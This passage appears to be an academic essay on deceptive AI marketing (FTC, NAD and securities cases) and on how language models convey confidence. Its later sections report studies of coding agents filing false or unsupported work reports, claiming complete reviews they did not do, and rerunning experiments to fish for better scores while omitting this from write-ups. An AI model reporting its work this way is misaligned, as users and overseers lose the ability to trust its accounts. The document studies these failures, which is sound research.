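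Asking a model whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable person doesn't work well. The model may repeat a legal textbook or give the answer the questioner seems to want. If it is shown two versions side by side, it may adjust its answers to look consistent. Arbel avoids these problems by treating each new session as a separate participant. Each session has no memory of the others and is shown only one version, chosen at random, of a scenario that is unlikely to be in the training data. Thousands of sessions then work like a randomized experiment.

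Arbel used this method to repeat three published studies of human judgment, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. The models reproduced some patterns that contradict legal textbooks:

- In judging carelessness, they gave more weight to whether people usually behave that way than to costs and benefits.
- They thought a lie about the essential nature of a transaction undermined consent more than a lie about some other detail, even one that mattered more to the person deceived.
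- They considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair, and were closer to ordinary consumers on this than to elite lawyers.

This is fairly good evidence that models can identify what matters to people. They were worse at estimating how much it matters, exaggerating some effects and understating others. That is a serious limitation for deception cases, because the net share misled is that kind of estimate. A simulation might correctly find that moving a disclaimer closer to the claim reduces confusion, but predict that 8% of people remain confused when the real figure is 30%.

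Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities, such as how many weeks a buyer may reasonably take to return something ordered online. They asked about half the people for a reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal amount, and they asked each model for a reasonable amount 20 times per question. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but another problem was that they varied much less than the human answers. Sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule.

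Averages can still be accurate despite this lack of variety, but the simulation may miss significant minorities. If 20% of people misread a sales page and a model gives the majority's reading in all 20 sessions, the simulated rate of misreading is zero. The models' answers were also more favorable to companies and the government than people's answers were, and closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. The bias toward companies would probably help the company in a consumer's case against it, and the demographic bias could hide confusion among the groups that the FTC and the European courts try hardest to protect.

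Patel and colleagues used short questions with no context and told the models to answer without showing any reasoning, so a more careful setup might produce more varied answers. They also did not ask what an advertisement meant. If the advertisement is itself a model's answer, a simulated reader built on the same model may share the mistake it is supposed to detect.

For now, simulations are more useful for preparing a survey than for replacing one. They can reveal a reading that the expert hadn't considered, or help choose between drafts of a disclaimer. A company could show its sales page to thousands of simulated readers before publishing it. If many of them took "20x more usage" to mean 20 times as much per month, the company would have good reason to ask real customers how they read it.

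## What companies claim for their AI products

Kahn sued Anthropic over how much usage a subscription included, a dispute that could also arise over a product without AI, such as a mobile phone plan. Most cases about AI marketing concern what the AI can do. Protzmann's *AI Washing and the Law* defines "AI washing", a term modeled on "greenwashing", as exaggerating or misrepresenting a product's AI capabilities. The term covers products that contain no AI as well as products whose AI does less than advertised.

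*Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's 'AI Washing' Cases* (Atleson, 2025) counts at least 13 FTC cases since 2023 over deceptive claims about AI or other automated tools. The four most recent involved products sold to businesses. FTC action over such products would help the dog groomer, whose purchase might fall outside both the EU directive and the California act that Kahn relied on.

The outcomes of these cases carry different weight. An FTC complaint means the agency has "reason to believe" a company broke the law. The FTC cases below all ended in settlements, so the allegations were not proven. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 to police itself, does decide whether evidence supports a claim, but companies follow its recommendations voluntarily.

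### Accuracy figures and rankings

Workado advertised its detector as more than 98% accurate at telling AI-written text from human writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) reports that in testing, the underlying model correctly classified non-academic AI-written text only about 53% of the time. According to Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025), the FTC said Workado hadn't built or trained the model. Someone else had trained it on abstracts of scholarly articles, and Workado never checked whether it worked as well on the marketing text that customers submitted.

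An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which may be unfair. If 53% is the share of AI-written texts that the model recognized, the comparison also depends on how often it wrongly flagged human writing. A coin toss would flag half of it. If the model never flagged human writing, it would have been right about 77% of the time on an even mix of AI and human texts, which is still far below 98%.

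In August 2025, the FTC voted 3–0 to approve the final settlement order with Workado. The order bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them, and requires it to email eligible customers about the settlement. It doesn't require Workado to pay anything.

IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, told trade customers that its technology had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. Although this sounds like puffery, it could be checked, because the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests facial recognition algorithms and publishes the results. There is no such ranking for a claim like "the best booking app around." According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, the company's algorithms were not among the top 100 in December 2023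 on one standard measure, how often software fails to match two pictures of the same person.

IntelliVision also claimed to have trained its software on "millions of faces". The FTC alleged that the company had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of those images. Even if there were millions of variants, a customer who cares about the number probably wants to know how many different people were in the training images.

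IntelliVision's promise of "zero gender or racial bias" was harder to assess because people disagree about what bias means. It could mean unequal error rates between groups, discriminatory intentions, or carelessness in training. The FTC alleged that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, declined to choose a definition. He reasoned that IntelliVision could have specified one and didn't, so it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation, including equal error rates. Under his approach, the seller bears the risk of an ambiguous claim, whereas courts that call a word puffery because it has no single meaning leave that risk with the buyer.

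A test report can also mislead. Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* describes the FTC's case against Evolv, which sells AI-powered security scanners. The agency alleged that Evolv didn't disclose that it had helped design a third party's test and had removed unfavorable information from the report. Evolv settled in November 2024.

### The robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions, at one point for $36 every two months, to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and the power to sue anyone "at the press of a button". Its website quoted the *Los Angeles Times* as finding the service "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer, but the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site the newspaper runs for young people.

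In its complaint *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC inferred what "robot lawyer" implied from the claims around it. A court might have treated the phrase alone as a metaphor, much as the FTC accepted that people use "miracle" loosely. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had represented its service as operating like a human lawyer, for example by applying the law to a subscriber's circumstances and watching for filing deadlines. People can check whether a service does those things. According to the complaint, when a user wanted to sue over an assault, the chatbot asked only for a short phrase describing the incident, gave the same irrelevant reply to any further question, and then produced a half-page letter.

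The FTC alleged that DoNotPay's employees had never tested the quality of most of its legal features and that the company had hired no lawyers to test them. If so, the comparison with a lawyer had no reasonable basis, and the agency didn't have to prove that every letter was bad. The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay falsely claimed it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, and that it advertised some documents subscribers couldn't get.

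ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The final order of early 2025 required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the order, DoNotPay may compare its service to a human lawyer only if it can back up the comparison.

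The order therefore allows such claims from a company that has the evidence. In a separate statement on the case, Ferguson (2024) wrote that the FTC was holding AI companies to the same standards of honesty as companies in any other industry. He also doubted that aggressively protecting lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a system could give accurate legal advice. But the evidence would have to match the claim. A high score on a bar exam wouldn't show that a service asks clients the right questions before it drafts a letter.

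Sellers also promise to replace less specialized workers. Loeb & Loeb describe two such settlements from 2026:

- Growth Cave promised that its software would "automate nearly 100%" of the work of running an online course. The FTC said that users had to do most of it by hand. The settlement included a judgment of nearly $50 million.
- Air AI claimed that its product could replace human customer-service staff and earn small businesses a lot of money. The FTC alleged that customers lost as much as $250,000. The settlement included an $18 million judgment and banned the operators from marketing business opportunities.

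### Features that had not arrived

Apple announced in June 2024 that a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence would come with the iPhone 16. The phone went on sale that September without them. Apple's web page nevertheless described the features under the words "Available Now". The National Advertising Division's *Apple Intelligence* (2025) gives the dates on which they arrived:

| Feature | Release |
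|---|---|
| First group of features | October 28, 2024 |
| Image tools and ChatGPT integration | December 11, 2024 |
| Priority Notifications | March 31, 2025 |
| New functions for Siri, Apple's voice assistant | Not released when the review closed in April 2025 |

Apple pointed to a footnote that led to small print at the bottom of the page, where it disclosed that some features would arrive "in the coming months". NAD found this disclosure neither prominent nor close enough to the claims. It also found that the disclosure contradicted the headline, when a disclosure may only qualify a claim. NAD concluded that when Apple first claimed that the notifications, image tools and ChatGPT integration were available, its evidence didn't support those claims.

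During the review, Apple put a bold notice under each Siri feature saying that it was "in development" and would come with a future update. NAD accepted the new wording. Apple also withdrew a commercial showing the new Siri, so NAD never decided whether it was misleading. Apple disagreed with the findings about features that had since become available, but agreed to follow the recommendations.

Customers had begun suing in March 2025 and later quoted NAD's findings in their complaint. In May 2026, they asked a federal judge in California to approve a $250 million settlement, in which Apple admitted no wrongdoing. *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI* (Berg, 2026) reports that buyers with valid claims would get $25 per device, or up to $95 if few people applied. The settlement covers about 37 million devices, but the fund could pay $25 on at most 10 million of them,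 even before legal fees. The $25 payment therefore depends on most owners not filing claims.

The customers' lawyers had commissioned a survey to estimate how much extra people paid because of the Siri marketing. It put the premium at 5.5%, or about $61 on an average price of $1,110. Across all the devices, that comes to $2.26 billion, roughly nine times the settlement. No court has tested this estimate, and Apple could have argued that people buy iPhones for many reasons and that it had already delivered nearly two dozen AI features.

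Apple also argued that any damages disappear once it delivers the missing features, a defense that Loeb & Loeb call "delivery cures deception". The settlement left this defense undecided. It has some force on damages, because a buyer who gets a feature a month late has lost less than one who never gets it. But late delivery doesn't make "Available Now" true on the day of purchase, and it does little for someone who would have bought a cheaper phone or waited.

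### Demonstrations and productivity

In December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which the model seemed to respond in real time to speech and live video. It recognized drawings and spotted a sleight-of-hand trick. Mon explains in *AI Is Amazing. Your Ads About It Still Have to Be True* that Google had in fact used still images and typed prompts, then shortened the answers and reduced the delays.

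The video opened with the notice "Sequences shortened throughout". Kelley Drye, the law firm where Mon is a partner, notes that viewers had to click "more" in the description under the video to see a fuller explanation. The opening notice was true but concerned speed, so a viewer could accept that Google had cut the pauses and still believe that Gemini had been watching a moving hand. According to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024), Google voluntarily unlisted the video after NAD opened an inquiry. This was not a ruling that Google had deceived anyone.

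Words such as "always", like edited videos, can give the impression that a product works without limits. Mon describes a smart refrigerator whose maker said owners would "always know" what was inside. The refrigerator could recognize 37 foods, but only if they were in the main compartment and either unpackaged or in clear containers. The maker agreed to drop the claim.

Microsoft advertised that its assistant Copilot worked "seamlessly" across a user's data. Many courts would probably hesitate to call "seamlessly" a factual claim, but the National Advertising Division (NAD) took it to mean that users could move between applications with few manual steps. This was often true, but Business Chat, a Copilot feature, required extra steps to match what Copilot could do inside a particular Office program. NAD recommended that Microsoft disclose the significant limitations, but didn't ask it to disclose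 minor ones.

Microsoft had also made productivity claims that, according to Protzmann of NAD, rested on users' perceptions rather than objective data. If 75% of groomers in a survey say that PawBook saves them time, its maker can advertise that result. To claim that PawBook saves groomers six hours a week, the maker would have to measure their hours, because people who enjoy using an app may misjudge how much time it saves them.

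Atleson thinks a broad claim that AI increases productivity may be puffery, while a claim that it does so by a specific amount could prompt regulators to ask for proof. Slogans such as "thinking partner" are even vaguer, although some users may take them as a promise of accuracy.

### Two rulings on claims to investors

Investors have also sued over AI claims. Law360 (2026) counts 7 securities suits related to AI in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. Two rulings reached opposite results within nine months of each other.

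In 2020, Itshak On and his sister Keren-Or On were raising money for Movado, a company planning a physiotherapy app. Their presentation to investors called it a "fully autonomous exercise coach" and said the app monitored users' posture and movement. Kevin Kulak lent the company $250,000 and never got it back. When Kulak's lawyers questioned her under oath, Keren-Or On described the platform as a "vision" and admitted that there was no working product when the presentation went out in June 2020.

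The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Kevin Kulak v. Itshak (“Itzik”) On, et al* (2026) found both sibling defendants liable for fraud without a trial, because they had produced no evidence that could change the result. The siblings argued that Kulak was complaining about "forward-looking statements". Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick replied that the presentation described the app in the present tense and never called it a work in progress. Claims about a large customer and about being the "only" product of its kind made it more reasonable for Kulak to believe the technology existed.

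Itshak On said that he was "not a technical person". McCormick held that a company president who seeks millions of dollars from investors should at least know whether the product works, and that On had been reckless. An executive therefore can't avoid liability for fraud just by not asking the engineers.

Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that Delaware courts won't always treat AI washing as puffery. That seems right, but the court's analysis of the fraud claim never mentions puffery, and the Ons no longer had a lawyer to raise it. McCormick also deferred a separate claim that the siblings had breached their duties to shareholders. The ruling is strong authority against describing a plan as a finished product, but it is less helpful with vaguer claims.

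The earlier ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Dolly v. GitLab Inc* (2025), went the company's way. Shareholders alleged that GitLab, whose platform helps teams to write and secure software, had exaggerated its AI features and the demand for them. The court sorted the statements into groups:

| What GitLab said | How the court treated it |
|---|---|
| "We feel good about our ability to compete." | Puffery |
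| It was "positioned as the leading" AI-powered platform of its kind | Puffery |
| A feature "will be generally available in our December product release" | Forward-looking |
| "We already have 14 AI features available to our customers." | Specific fact, but no adequate allegation that it was false |

US securities law protects a forecast if the company identifies it as one and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs can't show that the speaker knew it was false. GitLab had warned investors that its assumptions could prove wrong. The shareholders' claims about the 14 features failed instead because the complaint didn't identify any feature that was missing or fell short, although a former employee had said that the AI products didn't yet match the company's publicity. The court dismissed the case but allowed the shareholders to try again.

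National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) summarizes the ruling as finding that the AI statements were forward-looking or puffery. That summary makes the ruling look more opposed to the Delaware decision than it is. An advertisement by GitLab for an autonomous exercise coach would still have been a statement of present fact, and Kulak would probably have lost if the Ons had said only that they felt good about their ability to compete.

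The bigger difference was in the evidence. Kulak had a founder's sworn admission that the product didn't work. The GitLab shareholders had general complaints from former employees, and federal law required them to explain in detail why each statement was false before they could obtain the company's documents. Alston & Bird (2025) found that courts in other securities cases also examine claims that AI works without human labor but expect plaintiffs to allege specific facts showing the claims are false.

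The audiences also differed. Kulak received a pitch to fund one product, with no warnings. GitLab was addressing the stock market, which included professional analysts and had the company's risk disclosures.

### Common ground and conflicts

All of these authorities compared a claim with what was true, or what the company could support, when it made the claim. Apple's later updates didn't make "Available Now" accurate in September 2024. The GitLab shareholders couldn't rely on an April 2024 customer survey because the company had made its statements earlier. Timing is important for AI products because companies change them often. Workado's order requires evidence that is good enough and recent enough, so an accuracy test may no longer support a claim after the seller replaces the underlying model.

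The FTC also remained interested in such claims after a change of administration. In December 2025, it set aside an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, but that case was about customers using the tool to produce fake reviews, not about what Rytr had promised them.

The authorities are less consistent about vague words. NAD found that "seamlessly" conveyed a factual message, while the court in the Hismile case found that "instant" did not. The California court treated GitLab's "leading" as puffery, although a buyer could take it to mean the largest market share. If the court had applied Ferguson's approach to "bias", GitLab might have had to show that it led by some measure.

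The GitLab court treated "14 AI features" as a specific fact in one statement. In another, an executive said "I think" that having 14 AI features made the company unique, and the court listed the remark as an example of puffery. *Omnicare* suggests a better reading, in which the claim that the features made GitLab unique is an opinion but the number of features is still a factual claim. This distinction would not have changed the result, because the court found no adequate allegation that the number was wrong.

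Securities law and consumer protection law also differ on promises about future features. Suppose PawBook's maker announces, "Our AI will take deposits by March", although its engineers have told a manager that March is unlikely. If the company is publicly traded and attaches suitable warnings, securities law may protect the forecast whatever its executives believed. Atleson points out that consumer protection law has no such safe harbor for claims about what a product will do. A groomer who subscribed because of the announcement could therefore have a better case than a shareholder who bought stock because of it.

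## Confident answers and reports of finished work

Workado advertised one accuracy figure for its detector, and the FTC could compare that figure with test results. An assistant seldom gives such a figure, but its wording suggests how far to trust each answer. "PawBook takes deposits" sounds surer than "I think PawBook takes deposits", and a user who can't check has little else to judge by. If an assistant's unhedged statements are wrong much more often than users expect, they overstate its reliability, as a false accuracy figure on a website would.

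### Measuring calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she puts the chance of rain at 70%. Similarly, when a well-calibrated model assigns 70% confidence to its answers, about 70% of them are correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since a model that answers most questions correctly can still be badly calibrated, and one that answers few correctly can be perfectly calibrated if its confidence is correspondingly low.

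Researchers often summarize calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers, and take a weighted average of the gaps:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the bin's average confidence and its share of right answers. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about booking apps and gives its confidence each time:

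| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is $0.2 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.105$, so the assistant's confidence is off by 10.5 percentage points on average. The formula ignores the direction of each gap, but here both nonzero gaps come from overconfidence. The largest gap is in the bottom row, where a user has the least reason to double-check.

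A low ECE isn't enough to make confidence useful. The assistant in the table got 73 of the 100 answers right. If it had attached "73%" to every answer, its ECE would be zero, but the user couldn't tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The assistant's AUC is 0.60 if ties count as half, but it would be 0.5 if every answer had the same confidence.

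### What models know and what readers think they know

A chatbot's "confidence" can mean the probability the model assigns internally to an answer, the confidence its words express, or the confidence a reader takes from them. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure the internal probability by checking how likely the model is to produce "A", "B", "C" or "D" as its next word.

Models' internal probabilities are better calibrated than the confidence they express. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, then phrases such as "probably", and finally the percentages that models stated. The models were better calibrated in English than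 in the other six languages.

Terranova and colleagues asked ten native speakers of each language for the lowest and highest confidence that each phrase suggested. The average range was 39% to 61% in English and 47% to 69% in Italian. Japanese speakers read less confidence into the strongest phrases than speakers of most of the other languages did. An assistant that hedges properly in one language could therefore sound too sure in another, although the phrases inevitably differed between languages too.

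*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with readers' confidence in their answers. In two experiments, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, people read the models' default explanations. The table shows the AUC for each kind of confidence.

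| Model | Internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' confidence was a fair guide to which answers were likely to be wrong, but very little of that information reached the readers. Readers also overestimated how often the answers were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. With GPT-3.5, their calibration error was about 0.29, the same as everyone else's.

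The overestimate may be larger than it would be in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions across the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right, and people used to a better success rate would guess too high. Guessing too high doesn't explain the AUC results, because someone who guesses 20 points too high on every question can still rank the answers correctly.

In the second experiment, answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or no reasons at all. Expressions of doubt lowered readers' confidence considerably. Longer explanations raised it but didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without reasons. Four paragraphs in favor of the grooming plan could therefore make the groomer more confident in the advice,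 even if the extra paragraphs contain no evidence.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Readers' calibration and AUC improved on those responses. This was a simulation using existing responses, not a test of a chatbot that adjusts its own wording, but it suggests that hedges help readers when they match the model's confidence.

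Better hedging helped people know when to doubt an answer, but it didn't make their final answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They couldn't find better answers because they had no other source to consult, whereas the groomer could check PawBook's website.

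### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Their explanation for such errors has one part for each stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one that it hasn't seen. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the number of birthdays that appear exactly once in the text to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

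That result assumes the model answers as often as its training text does. It could avoid mistakes by saying "I don't know". The second part of the explanation is that later training doesn't teach it to, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by guessing and none by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests Kalai and colleagues examined scored answers this way. The other gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than an answer with made-up details.

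"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 0. With a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects $0.8 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$ point from answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 95% sure expects half a point, so it should answer.

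This explains why models guess, but not why they state their guesses so confidently. Under the usual scoring, "perhaps 3 July" earns as much as "3 July" if the date is right. Human raters mark down answers that express doubt, and their preferences probably explain more of the tone. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and their remedy depends on the people who run public tests. A developer can also change the scoring in its own training without waiting for them.

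### Current models

Tests from 2026 show large differences between companies in how well their models' confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost every answer in the 90–100% confidence range. In the easier of two conditions, those answers averaged 98.5% confidence and 82.9% were correct. In the harder condition, where the evidence was buried, the figures were 98.4% and 81.4%. A user told "98% sure" would expect one mistake in 50 answers but get about nine. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident in the harder one.

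Not all AI models are overconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.103, and was consistently underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367. Two models beat the human tester, and newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

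Models can also judge, to some extent, what they will be able to do. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had it attempt the rest. The estimates had an AUC of 0.714, so they were better than chance at separating the conjectures it would settle from those it wouldn't. AUC doesn't measure whether the estimates were too high overall, because lowering each one by 20 percentage points would leave it unchanged.

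These tests ask models for numbers, while users mostly get prose. Stated percentages were the worst-calibrated form of confidence in the multilingual study, so the tests may slightly understate the models' calibration. But *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews earlier findings that models drop hedges from their prose in favor of sounding helpful and decisive. In one of those studies, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, though users in those cases may most need to know how uncertain an answer is.

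### Conclusions that outgrow the evidence

A summary can be too strong without any word like "certainly". Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarized. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- The summary drops the numbers or the group studied, as in "parental warmth is protective".
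- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one sample becomes what happens generally.
- It turns a finding into advice, so that "patients benefit from this therapy" becomes "doctors should recommend this therapy".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many of the models' summaries contained one, first with a simple request for a summary and then with a request to avoid inaccuracies.

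| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models less accurate. Humans did better than the models when Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for a medical journal. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times higher in the models' summaries.

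Some of these conclusions may be justified, because the researchers checked only whether a summary went beyond its source, not whether the broader claim was true. A drug that reduced pain in a good trial may well reduce pain generally. The models are also all old. The finding still matters because ordinary calibration tests would miss this kind of overstatement. For example, if PawBook reduced missed appointments by 40% at twelve hair salons last spring, an assistant could turn that into "PawBook cuts missed appointments by 40%" just by leaving out the mention of the salons and changing the tense.

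### Reports of work that didn't happen

A coding agent leaves a session record of the commands it ran and the files it opened. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compared 435 reports from randomly chosen sessions with those records. It found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%), and three or more in 57. It didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent hadn't tested it.

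Many such claims are easy to believe because they are based on real work. One agent ran a code checker, kept only the output line showing that 236 files had been checked, and reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, so the agent assured the user that the plugin wouldn't hang on startup. The user tried it immediately, and it hung. A third agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result came from the previous version.

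When a user caught the problem and the agent admitted it, resolving it took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and about 13 minutes of recorded work. The median time was under six minutes, so a few long cases account for much of that average.

An agent can also claim to have been more thorough than it was. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gave twelve models folders of files to review and asked them to report how they had done it. An agent got credit for a file if it saw a single line unique to that file, yet agents missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. They admitted the gap in only a fifth of the incomplete reviews. The table shows what some of the models reported in such cases.

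| Model | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok-4.6 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 37% | 58% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their users knew the review was partial.

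These rates come from tasks that the researchers deliberately made demanding, because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior. The rates therefore don't measure how often an agent overclaims in ordinary work, though the 37% from real coding sessions suggests that it isn't rare. The researchers also developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which could make the comparison unfair to Anthropic.

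*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* reports that Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents (helper agents it delegates work to) without verifying them. OpenAI traced its earlier model o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding models for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, which came after that change, still claimed completeness or didn't mention the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews. The change may have helped with impossible tasks but not with those that are merely tedious.

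A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for speed, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up entirely.

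The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without saying that the methods did little or came largely from existing work. Owen and Bye judge that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They are therefore examples of paltering, and are harder to catch than "All clean" because a reader who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong. Epoch's researchers had to go through the experiments to find the omissions.

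The session record may not show whether a claim about abilities or qualifications is true. If a chatbot tells a user that it is a licensed therapist, someone has to check the licensing register. That claim is as definite as one about a test run, and nobody could mistake it for enthusiasm. Because of it, the user will take the chatbot's later advice as an expert's opinion.

### What a plain sentence implies

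A plain statement implies that the speaker has grounds for it, even if they don't say what those grounds are. When somebody says "PawBook takes deposits," a listener can fairly ask how they know, and "I have no idea, I just said it" would sound like a confession. Hedging is further evidence of this, because adding "I think" weakens the statement, which it wouldn't do if the plain version conveyed nothing about the speaker's grounds.

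Readers do hear a difference. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated from 0 to 100 for how confident they sounded:

| Sentence | Ratings |
|---|---|
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | 45–65 |
| "I would say Zerxus is 6 feet in height." | 55–70 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | 70–85 |
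| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | 85–95 |

The plain sentence about the meeting averages roughly 78. Five readers and one sentence are weak evidence, but the order is what we would expect, since a plain statement conveys substantial confidence but not certainty.

Users who know that chatbots make mistakes still can't tell which answers are wrong. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, readers' ratings left room for mistakes but overestimated how accurate the answers were. Both points weaken an objection an AI company could raise, that nobody takes a chatbot's plain statements as well founded because everybody knows chatbots make mistakes.

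A more interesting objection is that a model doesn't have grounds the way a person does. It may have only an internal probability, with no document or observation to point to. That probability is still useful, since it separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well in the same experiments. The user needs the statement to be reliable, whatever makes it so.

A plain factual sentence from an assistant implies only that the statement is likely enough to be true for the user to rely on it in the circumstances, not that the assistant looked anything up. Context can remove this implication, for example if the user has asked for a story or a wild guess. Otherwise, we can test whether the implication is accurate by comparing how often such sentences are right with how often readers expect them to be. If readers expect 78% and the assistant is right 80% of the time, its plain style doesn't mislead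 readers on average. If the assistant is right half the time, that style overstates its reliability, even though no sentence mentions confidence.

Sentence (B), "It will make a profit in its first year", fails this test unless the assistant knows much more than the user told it. To have grounds for the forecast, it would need to know at least the groomer's costs, prices and likely number of customers. Suppose, for illustration, that 55% of similar businesses make a profit in their first year. If the user takes the sentence to mean a 78% chance, the assistant has overstated the odds by 23 points, and the forecast could decide whether the user signs a lease.

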